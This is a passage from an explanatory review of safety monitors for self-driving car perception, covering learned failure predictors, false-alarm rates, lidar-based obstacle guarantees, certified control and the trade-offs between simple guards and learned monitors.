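| *TRIM* | Any missed road user up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side |

None of these definitions depends on the car's speed or the likelihood of a collision. Engineers could use a stricter definition, since the training data includes the ground truth needed to compute criticality scores and compare planned paths. They could label a frame as an error only if the miss would have required hard braking, and train the monitor to predict that label. On the road, the monitor would then estimate the danger without the ground truth. But dangerous misses are rare, so the monitor would have far fewer examples to learn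 from.

Mistakes in the ground truth also affect the monitor. If the people who labelled an image overlooked the same pedestrian as the detector, the image counts as error-free, and the monitor learns to accept it.

### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use a second vision network to help check the first. The detector is YOLOv8. The second network is DINO, a general-purpose network that learned from images without human labels. The monitor turns the detector's activations into a list of 64 numbers, using some information from DINO, and turns DINO's description of the image into another list of 64. It then compares the two:

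similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the lists, *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lists' lengths as vectors. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Training makes the lists similar when the detector has found everyone and dissimilar when it has missed someone. The monitor rejects an image if the similarity is below 0.843.

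The monitor is meant to reject unfamiliar images by default. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always have a similarity close to 0, so the monitor raises an alarm if an unfamiliar image produces unrelated lists.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained and tuned the monitor on 64,115 COCO images containing people, and tested it on another 2,693. They counted a person as missed if no predicted box with a confidence of at least 0.5 overlapped the true box by at least 0.5. They then tested the monitor on COCO-O, which contains six other kinds of image: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

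The next table shows what percentage of people the detector found in the images that each monitor accepted. Engineers set each monitor's threshold so that 5% of error-free COCO images would raise a false alarm. The last column gives the best result from several monitors that measure only how unfamiliar an image is.

| Test images | No monitor | Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | Best unfamiliarity monitor |
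|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Bad weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Average of the six other kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

On ordinary COCO images, the detector missed about 16 of every 100 people in the accepted images, compared with 36 without the monitor. The monitor lowered this rate by rejecting many of the images in which the detector missed people, not by finding those people. The outcome for them would depend on the recovery action. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.93 for the monitor, but not the share of error images it caught at this setting.

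The improvement was much smaller under changed conditions. In bad weather, misses in accepted images fell only from 34 to 29 per 100 people. Across all six kinds of image, the detector still missed about two-thirds of the people in accepted images, so rejecting strange images by default did not work reliably. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both new and familiar kinds of image, but this contradicts the 34.2% in its results. The false-alarm rate on these images may have differed from 5%, because the threshold stayed the same.

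The monitor has only 2.6 million trained parameters, but it also needs DINO, which has 86 million. Zimmermann and colleagues say that running both large networks adds significant overhead but do not measure the delay. They suggest checking only some video frames, which would save computation but delay some alarms.

### TRIM

The monitor in *TRIM* needs much less computation. It checks CenterPoint, a detector that locates objects in three dimensions from laser scans. CenterPoint's activations form hundreds of maps, called channels, of the area around the car. For each channel, the monitor calculates five statistics: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses 384 channels, so it reduces each frame to 1,920 numbers.

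A small network then takes these statistics from four frames as input. A sequence might show that an object is gradually disappearing behind a van, which a single frame may not show. The network has 418,817 parameters and takes 0.159 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor. Calculating the statistics takes up to another millisecond on a powerful graphics card, and neither time includes running the detector.

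The monitor was trained on 560 driving scenes from nuScenes and tested on 150 others. A frame counted as an error if the detector placed no object of the right class within 3 metres of a real road user in the area ahead. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15.25%) were errors.

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence score | 0.436 |
| Distance from familiar, error-free activations | 0.617 |
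| Trained on one frame | 0.686 |
| Trained on four frames | 0.704 |

Using four frames instead of one helped only slightly. When set to catch 95% of the frames with errors, the four-frame monitor raised false alarms on 75.9% of error-free frames, compared with 81.8% for the single-frame version. At a detection rate of 99%, every version raised false alarms on more than 90% of error-free frames.

A slightly different version of the monitor could predict errors half a second ahead about as well as it could detect current errors. This might give the car more time to react, but some of these errors had probably already begun when the monitor predicted them, since a detector can miss the same object for several frames. The researchers tested only one detector and one dataset, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work with another laser scanner or in another city.

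### How many alarms would a driver get?

At two frames a second, the rate in nuScenes, a car processes 7,200 frames an hour. If 15.25% are error frames, there are 1,098 error frames and 6,102 others. A monitor that catches 95% of the error frames and falsely flags 75.9% of the rest raises about 1,043 correct alarms and 4,631 false ones an hour. The table repeats this calculation for other settings of the four-frame monitor.

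| Error frames caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 549 | 1,458 | 73% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 878 | 3,063 | 78% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 988 | 3,917 | 80% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 1,043 | 4,631 | 82% |

Random alarms would be false about 85% of the time. Alarms on neighbouring frames could count as one event, but at the 95% setting the monitor raises an alarm on nearly four out of five frames, so a car that stopped for every alarm would hardly move. *TRIM* therefore presents the monitor as one source of evidence among others rather than a safety mechanism on its own.

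Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms if it looked for dangerous misses, because these are much rarer than misses in general. The share of alarms that are correct is:

correct share = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

- *p* is the share of frames with a dangerous miss
- *d* is the share of those frames that the monitor catches
- *f* is the false-alarm rate on all other frames

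Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous misses with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the camera records ten frames a second.

| Frames with a dangerous miss | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 342 | 1,782 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 34 | 1,798 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 | 1,800 | 0.2% |

In the last row, only about one alarm in 500 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may start ignoring a monitor with too many false alarms, or turn it off.

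One remedy, which they also suggest, is to wait for several alarms in a row before acting. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only about four or five times an hour at a 5% false-alarm rate. In practice, they are likely to come in runs, as misses do. Waiting also delays the response, though only by 0.2 seconds for three frames at this frame rate.

### What has the monitor learned?

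A monitor can get a good AUROC by recognising difficult scenes rather than the errors themselves. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found an example in a network that plans a car's path. They trained monitors to predict when the planned direction would differ from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. A monitor given only the driving command, such as "turn left", had an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

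They also tested whether a monitor needs the network's activations. For large errors in the planned path, a monitor using activations scored 0.868. A monitor using only the car's motion, the command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the activations did not measurably improve it. The result was similar for a network that maps road lanes.

These experiments concerned plans and lane maps, so they do not show that activations are useless for predicting missed pedestrians. But they suggest testing a monitor that uses the number and positions of the reported objects, which *TRIM* does not do. Such a monitor might perform nearly as well as one that uses activations, since *TRIM*'s error frames tend to contain more objects. *TRIM* compares activations only with the highest confidence score, which may make them look more useful than they are.

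### Does the monitor need a monitor?

Engineers would have to assure a learned monitor too, and like the detector, it has no complete specification. They have only labelled examples to define the frames on which it should raise an alarm. They also cannot interpret its weights as they can the fuzzy rules in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. The monitor's small size is not enough to assure it, because its inputs are activations from the much larger detector.

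An activation monitor may also fail when the detector fails. Dario and colleagues tested theirs on runway images with heavy artificial noise, which made the detector wrong on 82% of them. The monitor raised an alarm on only 6% of the images the detector got wrong, but on 46% of those it got right. On ordinary images, the figures were 20% and 8%. One likely reason is that the monitor checks activations only for boxes the detector outputs, so if noise hides the runway completely, it has nothing to check. The simple check on image properties rejected every noisy image.

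A monitor that is more independent of the network it checks can help. Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors of a network that classifies small photographs, some with altered brightness. The monitor that used the classifier's own activations caught 74 errors per 1,000 images, the same number that random alarms at the same rate would catch. A monitor with a separately trained network caught 184, compared with about 158 for random alarms. But independence alone is not enough. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor on DINO's output without the detector's activations, the detector found 69.1% of people in the COCO images that the monitor accepted, compared with 84.5% for the full system.

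Defenders of learned monitors can reply that a monitor can reduce risk without being perfect or fully independent. If it catches half of the dangerous misses in time, and the car responds safely, it halves the danger from those misses. A catch rate like this is also much easier to test than a failure rate of one in a billion hours. If a monitor caught all of 29 randomly chosen dangerous misses, engineers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of misses of that kind.

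The reply is sound as long as false alarms do little harm. Suppose a detector makes a miss that would cause a crash once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches half of these misses. The monitor then prevents one crash every 2,000 hours. If it also raises ten false alarms an hour, it raises 20,000 in that time. If more than one in 20,000 responses to false alarms causes a crash, the monitor causes more crashes than it prevents. Slowing down gently might stay below that rate even if emergency braking did not.

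The benefit can also disappear when engineers improve the system the monitor checks. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that further training could make the controller safer but the whole vehicle less safe, because the monitor became less effective.

The same could happen with a detector. Suppose it makes 100 dangerous misses in a test and the monitor catches 80, leaving 20 undetected. A new version of the detector makes only 35, but the monitor catches just 10 because the update mostly fixed misses that the monitor used to catch. That leaves 25 undetected, so the car is less safe even though the detector is better. Engineers therefore have to test the detector and monitor together after each update. If the monitor uses the detector's activations as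 input, they will probably also have to retrain it, because the update changes those activations.

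## Can a simpler sensor or algorithm catch the dangerous errors?

Nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian, but a car that never hits anything solid will never hit a pedestrian. Engineers can therefore replace "do not hit a pedestrian" with the stricter requirement "do not hit anything solid", which a monitor can check by measuring distances. In this pattern, which Salay and Czarnecki call a safety envelope, engineers strengthen the safety requirement until they can specify it completely, then write ordinary software to enforce it. A learned classifier can still help the car drive well inside the envelope.

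### The "any obstacle" requirement

Ferreira and colleagues found that a car was nearly unusable if it stopped whenever a simple laser signal showed something ahead. A lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions, gives a monitor enough detail to ignore the road surface, bridges overhead and anything outside the car's path, and to brake only for solid objects the car is about to hit.

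Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, explain why avoiding a collision does not require categories. If the obstacles on a road occupy the areas *O*₁, *O*₂ and *O*₃, the car has to stay out of the combined area:

*O* = *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ *O*₃

This area is the same whether the software reports a pedestrian and two litter bins or three unknown objects. Categories are still useful for predicting how the area will change as the objects move.

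The monitor needs only the distance to each obstacle and a line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting that obstacle. Reporting an obstacle too close may cause needless braking, but reporting it too far away can cause a crash. Bansal and colleagues therefore limit overestimates to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance. An obstacle 30 metres away may be reported at 31.6 metres at most, and the car can allow for that error when it calculates its braking distance.

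### A monitor built from lidar points

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, built a monitor that looks for objects the main detector has missed. It works in five steps:

1. Arrange the lidar points in a grid, with a row for each laser and a column for each direction.
2. Work up each column from the road near the car. A slope of up to 5° between neighbouring points counts as road, and a steeper rise suggests an obstacle.
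3. Give each point an obstacle score from 0 to 1. Points on the road, or high enough for the car to pass underneath, score 0.
4. Keep every point that scores above 0.9. Keep a point between 0.5 and 0.9 only if two learned filters give it enough support.
5. Mark the remaining points on an occupancy grid, a map of the area divided into small cells, and compare the occupied cells with the detector's list of objects.

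An occupied cell where the detector reports nothing suggests a missed object. One learned filter uses the lidar data to estimate which cells contain objects, and the other labels the camera image's pixels as car, road, sky and so on. Neither filter can delete a point that scores above 0.9.

Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings from Lyft's public driving dataset. They counted 3,046 objects on the road, up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The main detector was PointPillars, a neural network that also uses lidar.

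| System | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| Monitor, geometry only, sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| Monitor, geometry only, normal setting | 15 | 41 |
| Monitor with learned filters | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars at 0.5 plus the full monitor | 4 | 62 |

The full monitor missed 0.13% of the objects, which the paper reports as under 0.2%. All four missed objects were vehicles largely hidden behind a closer car that the monitor had detected. The paper's false-alarm rate of under 2% is the share of the monitor's detections that were false (59 out of 3,101). It is not a rate per frame or per hour, so it does not measure how often a car would brake needlessly. Causes of the false detections included low branches, roadside plants and spray behind another car.

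Using geometry alone, the monitor could have few misses or few false alarms, but not both. The learned filters largely removed this trade-off, so the monitor's best result depends partly on machine learning. But even if both filters rejected every ambiguous point, the monitor would miss only 15 objects, compared with 90 for PointPillars at the 0.5 threshold.

The tested area reaches only 36 metres, which at 50 km/h is enough to stop on the dry road in the earlier example but not on the wet one. The detector and the monitor also use the same lidar, so a fault in the lidar could make both fail. Buerkle and colleagues recommend adding other kinds of sensor.

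### Proving that the lidar will detect an obstacle

Good test results do not guarantee that the next obstacle will be detected. Bansal and colleagues therefore analysed Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that finds obstacles in lidar data without machine learning, and proved conditions under which it must detect an obstacle.

The algorithm calculates the slope between neighbouring points in each column. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm reports an obstacle.

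Suppose one beam hits the road just in front of an upright obstacle and the next two beams up hit the obstacle. The slope from the road point to the first obstacle point is *s*, and the slope between the two obstacle points is 90°. The slope therefore changes by *s* and then by 90° − *s*. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, and the algorithm always detects the obstacle. When a single beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if *s* is above 10°.

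The remaining question is how tall an obstacle must be for two beams to hit it. The height of a beam above the road is:

*h* = *H* − *D* × tan(*x*)

- *H* is the height of the lidar
- *D* is the horizontal distance from the lidar
- *x* is the beam's angle below the horizontal

The lidar in the paper's example is 2.184 metres above the road and has 64 beams spread over 20°. At 30 metres, a beam angled 4° downwards is about 9 centimetres above the road, and the next beam up is at about 25 centimetres if the beams are evenly spaced. The table gives a rough estimate of how tall an object must be to guarantee two hits wherever the beams fall. The last column gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within the given distance, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

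| Distance | Height that guarantees two hits | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 17 cm | 39 km/h |
| 30 m | 33 cm | 58 km/h |
| 60 m | 67 cm | 86 km/h |
| 75 m | 83 cm | 98 km/h |

Engineers can use such figures to turn a safety standard into a speed limit. A standing adult is tall enough at every distance in the table. A person lying in the road might be only 25 centimetres high, so the car would have to stay just below 50 km/h to be sure of stopping, even if the body reflected the beams like an upright box.

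The guarantee has other conditions:

- The beams must return from the first solid thing they hit. Fog, rain, dust and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The lidar on the roof therefore cannot cover the nearest 6.7 metres, where the car needs other sensors.

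Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to sloping roads, sloping obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground and small errors in the measured distances. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the guarantee to air taxis and describes it as covering obstacles with flat surfaces, such as boxes. For pedestrians, whose shape is irregular, the evidence comes more from tests than from the proof.

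The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were outside the lidar's blind area and could have collided with the car. An automatic check found that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these well enough and had possibly missed 163. After examining the 163 by hand, the researchers concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. They attributed 153 of the apparent misses to labels that were larger than the real object or out of place, and the other 10 to the algorithm splitting one object into several pieces.

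The same car or pedestrian appears in many frames, so the 7,565 cases were not independent. If they had been, this result would support a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 with 95% confidence, but the actual evidence is weaker. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves, and none of the scenes had fog or rain.

### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this algorithm to check a neural-network detector. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the network has missed and the car could hit it, the safety software takes over and brakes. The paper also derives speed limits within which the car avoids a collision despite the network's miss, if the assumptions hold. When the researchers removed objects from the network's output in simulations, the safety software responded as predicted.

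The design targets failures to detect obstacles, which have caused fatal crashes. The paper lists four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the Uber crash. In the other three, the driving software failed to detect something in the vehicle's path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash cushion. To avoid these crashes, the software needed only to detect that something solid was in the way, not to identify it.

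Bad weather severely weakens the guarantee. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 75 metres would fall to 7.5 metres in haze, and the car in the table could stop within that distance only if it were travelling at 25 km/h or less. In dense fog the range would fall to 75 centimetres, well inside the roof lidar's blind area. The rule probably exaggerates the loss, because it ignores how the signal weakens with distance in clear air. But the monitor must also detect haze and estimate its own range, which Bansal and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

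### Certified control

A lidar monitor also has to deal with snow. If it brakes when only a few points are close, snowflakes can stop the car. If it waits until 10% of the points are close, it may miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10%. Software that filters out the snow would help but would make the monitor more complicated.

In *Certified Control* (2021), Jackson, Richmond and colleagues say a monitor should be simple enough to verify, tolerant enough to step in only when necessary, and sensitive enough to prevent crashes in a wide range of conditions. They argue that these aims conflict, and that a monitor that itself interprets the scene cannot achieve all three.

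In their design, the primary system must prove to the monitor that the path is clear. It filters out the snow and chooses lidar points that support its plan to keep driving. It sends these points to the monitor in a "certificate", and the monitor stops the car unless the certificate passes three checks:

- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the points reach both sides of the lane, and the top and bottom of the space the car will drive through
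- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit

Each point in the certificate shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the largest permitted gap between points is 20 centimetres horizontally and vertically, a box 30 centimetres wide and high within the stopping distance would block at least one of the beams, so the primary system could include that point only by fabricating it. The lidar would prevent this by signing each measurement with a secret code. Checking the certificate is much simpler than deciding which points are snow.

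This design also handles missing data more safely than an obstacle detector does. If a black object absorbs the laser light, the detector may receive no points from it and report an empty road. A certificate would have a gap there, and the car would stop. Glass remains a problem because a beam can pass through it and return from something behind. An open road could also be a problem because a beam that hits nothing within range produces no point to put in the certificate.

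Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, the monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. The researchers then changed the primary system so that it wrongly filtered out thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificate because the missing points left gaps. The tests did not include the signatures for lidar points, and the stopping distance was fixed at the value for the car's top speed.

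The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the researchers proved by hand that it performs its checks correctly. The software that produced the certificate had 2,162 lines. The researchers wrote 98 of these, and most of the others belonged to two general-purpose libraries. The library code still belongs in the comparison because a monitor that filtered snow itself would have to rely on similar code.

The certificate rules out only obstacles that are both wider and taller than the permitted gaps, so a thin pole could go undetected. Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain in *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the paper, that the car's lidar had only 16 rows of lasers, and its points were far denser along each row than between rows. Thin horizontal objects are therefore harder to rule out than thin vertical ones.

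Jackson and colleagues also tried certificates for lane markings. The primary system supplied a camera image and the positions of the lane lines, and the monitor checked that the lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines. It also rejected correct ones when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which the researchers consider too slow for a real car.

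Some false lane lines could pass these checks. For example, cars are known to mistake sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane line. The researchers imitated this with a strip of tape on a raised platform and added lidar points to the certificate. The monitor then rejected the line because it was not on the ground. However, it relied on the primary system's estimate of where the ground was and could not check that estimate.

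### The case for and against emergency-braking guards

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, a simple guard. Bloomfield and Rushby consider whether a similar guard, built without machine learning, could be the assured backup for a self-driving car.

The argument for simple guards is that the cause of an emergency hardly matters in the last second. Whether the planner made a mistake or the detector missed a pedestrian, the car can do little except brake or swerve. A small set of guards might therefore cover a wide range of failures, if engineers could show that the guards always choose a suitable response. Braking is easier to assure than swerving, because swerving safely requires information about the next lane.

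Bloomfield and Rushby mainly object that such a guard covers only some hazards. They cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side collisions at junctions. A self-driving car can also cause harm without hitting anything, for example by blocking a fire engine.

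A simple guard may also have to brake hard where more sophisticated perception could detect the danger earlier and slow the car gently. At high speed, the guard may act too late. At 120 km/h, the car in the earlier table needs about 109 metres to stop, which is more than the lidar's 75-metre range.

A guard can interfere with a good plan. Suppose the primary system correctly calculates that it can safely merge into a short gap, but the guard would brake as soon as the gap fell below the guard's limit. The primary system then has to predict when the guard will brake and choose a worse manoeuvre to avoid this. Engineers therefore have to design the two together, which makes it harder to keep them independent.

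Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a safety system between the primary system and the emergency guard. In their example, the primary system recognises a cardboard box on the road and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect the box only as an unknown obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. The safety system also treats the box as an unknown obstacle, but acts earlier and changes lanes. It could use machine learning, because the emergency guard would still provide the assured protection. The safety system would make emergency braking rarer, but the guard still would not brake for hazards it cannot detect.

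They also propose different guards for different conditions. In traffic, a forward-facing radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead and limit the car's speed. Another assured component would then have to determine which guard to use.

### When the primary system improves

Terrosi and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to test whether the share of crashes a simple monitor prevents stays constant as the primary system improves. If it did, engineers could measure that share once and rely on it while they improved the system. The researchers saved a learned controller at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, with and without the same monitor. The monitor used lidar and no machine learning to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and it braked if the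 car was about to hit one.

They define the monitor's coverage as the share of the controller's crashes that it prevents, so:

crashes with the monitor = crashes without it × (1 − coverage)

The table shows the results for the lightest traffic.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.12 |
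| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.12 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the controller had 26% fewer crashes at stage 5 than at stage 2 without the monitor, but 18% more with it.

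As in the earlier example of an updated detector, training had mainly removed crashes that the monitor could already prevent. An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same since stage 2 would predict an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5 across the four traffic levels, but the true average was 0.174.

The monitor still made every version of the controller safer. The simulated cars were also far worse than any real one, and even the best crashed every few kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can happen, not that it will be common in practice.

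The experiment did not measure the harm from false alarms. The researchers let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash that would otherwise have happened, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. It raised false alarms in about 0.4% to 1% of safe frames, or roughly 140 to 360 frames an hour at ten frames a second.

### What geometry cannot settle

A lidar can measure the size and position of a plastic bag, but these do not show whether the car can safely drive through it. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a paper bag and a falling rock that block the same laser beams. A monitor that uses only shape and distance must treat them alike, so the car will either brake needlessly for the bag or ignore the rock along with other small objects.

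A red traffic light creates the opposite problem, because nothing solid blocks the car's path. The monitor could accept a plan to drive straight through the junction and react only when another car crosses in front, perhaps too late to stop. To enforce the light, it would need to find the signal, recognise its colour and work out which lane it applies to. Lane markings also guide drivers without physically stopping them.

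A lidar can easily detect a person about to step into the road, but she is not yet in the car's path. Suppose she is standing one metre from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and starts walking towards that path at 1.5 m/s when the car is 25 metres away. She enters it about 0.7 seconds later, when the car is 16 metres away. If the monitor reacts only then, the car hits her at about 34 km/h.

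If the monitor instead reacted to anyone who might step out in time to be hit, it would raise far too many alarms, because people on pavements are often that close to traffic. The worst-case method that Antonante and colleagues tested had the same problem. A human driver would notice whether a pedestrian was looking at the traffic or talking to a friend at a bus stop. Bloomfield and Rushby include where pedestrians are looking among the details that the primary system needs to predict their movements. A monitor that measures only distance and shape cannot check whether the primary system has judged a pedestrian's gaze correctly.

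## Must the monitor be as complex as the system it checks?

A monitor can be much smaller than the vision system it checks. Jackson and colleagues' certificate checker, for example, had 32 lines of code. But a small monitor isn't necessarily easy to assure, and one that caught every missed pedestrian without any false alarms would amount to an excellent pedestrian detector. Whether a monitor must be as complex as the system it checks depends partly on what "complex" means.

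### Four meanings of "complex"

Engineers may have any of these in mind when they call a monitor complex:

- model size, the number of learned parameters or lines of code
- computation, the work that the monitor does for each image
- training data, the number of labelled examples that engineers need to build it
- difficulty of assurance, the evidence and argument that engineers need before they can rely on it

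A monitor can be simple in one sense and complex in another. A program that tries every possible answer may be a few lines long but take longer than the age of the universe to finish. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction trains only 2.6 million parameters but must also run a network with 86 million. A small learned monitor can still need thousands of examples of dangerous misses, which a good detector rarely makes.

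Checking a model doesn't always take less data than learning one. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) studied how many examples a checker needs to verify a model with help from an untrusted party. For some kinds of model, the checker needs fewer examples than it would need to learn the model, but for at least one kind it needs about as many. These results concern a single check of a finished model rather than an alarm for each camera frame.

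For a safety argument, the most important sense of "complex" is how hard a component is to assure. Fenn and colleagues note that aviation engineers normally assume a monitor costs much less to develop and assure than the function it checks. Under current aviation practice, a monitor assured to level A, the most demanding of five levels, allows the function to drop to level C but no lower. The monitor must also detect every failure of the function in all operating conditions, and no failure of the function may make the monitor fail. Fenn and colleagues think keeping the two components separate may meet the last requirement, but they consider it unclear whether a learned function can reach level C or whether a monitor can detect all its failures.

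They also warn that the software deciding when to switch to the recovery action may have to weigh uncertain evidence. If it uses machine learning to do this, the whole protective scheme can be at least as hard to assure as the original function.

### The dilemma over the monitor's world model

A monitor that checks a planned path needs a world model that resembles the planner's. Jha and colleagues see a dilemma in how to build it. If the model is built with conventional software, it will probably be less accurate than the primary system's, so the monitor will raise false alarms. If it is just as accurate, the primary system could have used conventional software too. But if the model is built with machine learning, engineers again have to assure a learned perception system.

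Suppose a car plans to pass a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, and the monitor requires at least 1 metre. If the monitor's own model can misplace the cyclist by a metre, the real gap could be as small as half a metre, so the monitor has to reject a safe manoeuvre.

Jha and colleagues argue that a second learned perception system for the monitor would be expensive but would surely get less development and testing than the primary one, so it would be less capable and less trustworthy. They conclude that a learned monitor should share some or all of the primary system's sensors and software.

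Their preferred design is an "integrated" monitor, which uses either the primary system's world model or a "shadow" model built from much the same sensors and software but adapted to the monitor's task. Engineers then concentrate on keeping that model accurate, using the predictive processing described earlier, and conventional software can check planned actions against it. The weakness is that if the primary system's perception cannot detect red cars, the monitor will not detect them either.

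An "independent" monitor has its own sensors and makes its decisions with little reference to the plan. Jha and colleagues endorse this kind for two limited jobs, last-second protection and checking that the car is within its operational design domain. Conventional software could plausibly do both, because neither requires the primary system's detailed picture of the road. But a monitor that ignores the plan can cause harm. In one of their examples, the car moves over to give a cyclist plenty of room, and a lane-keeping monitor steers it back towards the cyclist.

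Bloomfield and Rushby give independent monitors a larger role, although Rushby co-wrote both papers. They say they are "torn between" conventional guards, whose interventions may be unacceptably crude, and learned guards, which nobody can assure. The table summarises their verdicts on several designs.

| What engineers add to a learned primary system | Can they assure the result? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
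| A conventional backup guard with its own sensing | Yes, for the hazards that the guard covers |
| A conventional check on actions, using the primary system's world model | No |
| The same check, using a second learned perception system and world model | No |
| The same check, with two different perception systems contributing to one world model | Weakly |
| The previous design plus the conventional backup guard | Yes, and the guard should have to act less often |

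Every design with a "yes" includes a conventional backup guard. Bloomfield and Rushby still find predictive processing attractive, but think it can justify only modest confidence, so its role is to reduce how often the guard has to intervene. They compare this with nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a shutdown system provides the guarantee. The second system isn't assured to the same standard as the shutdown system, but it reduces the number of expensive emergency shutdowns.

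In their model safety argument, Bloomfield and colleagues also keep machine learning out of the guards. They reason that the guards need more assurance than the learned sensor, and that machine learning could make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify.

The dilemma is less severe if the monitor's task is easier than the primary system's. For example, conventional software may be able to detect that something is blocking the road even if it can't drive. But if the monitor has to flag every perception error and nothing else, its task may not be any easier.

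### Turning an error detector into a classifier

Suppose a network only has to decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, and a perfect monitor raises an alarm exactly when the network is wrong. If the network answers "no pedestrian" and the monitor raises an alarm, there must be a pedestrian. If the network answers "pedestrian" and the monitor raises an alarm, there must be none. Reversing every flagged answer therefore gives a perfect classifier:

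truth = *f*(*x*) ⊕ *m*(*x*)

- *x* is the image
- *f*(*x*) is the network's answer, 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian"
- *m*(*x*) is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 if it does not
- ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same

With an imperfect monitor, the reversed answers are wrong exactly where the monitor is wrong. The table shows two invented monitors for a network that gets 500 of 10,000 images wrong.

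| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors after reversing flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 95 | 195 |
| B | 250 | 475 | 725 |

Engineers could combine monitor A with the network to get a better classifier by reversing every answer that A flags, which would cut the errors from 500 to 195. Doing the same with monitor B would make the results worse, because reversing helps only if more than half of the alarms are correct. Monitor B could still be useful if the car slows down when B raises an alarm, instead of acting on the opposite answer.

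Real detectors produce lists of boxes, so engineers can't correct a wrong output by reversing it. An alarm might mean that the list is missing a pedestrian, without showing where the pedestrian is. But a monitor that has to work with every possible primary system must still be a pedestrian detector itself, because when it receives an image with the answer "no pedestrian", it must raise an alarm exactly when the image contains one.

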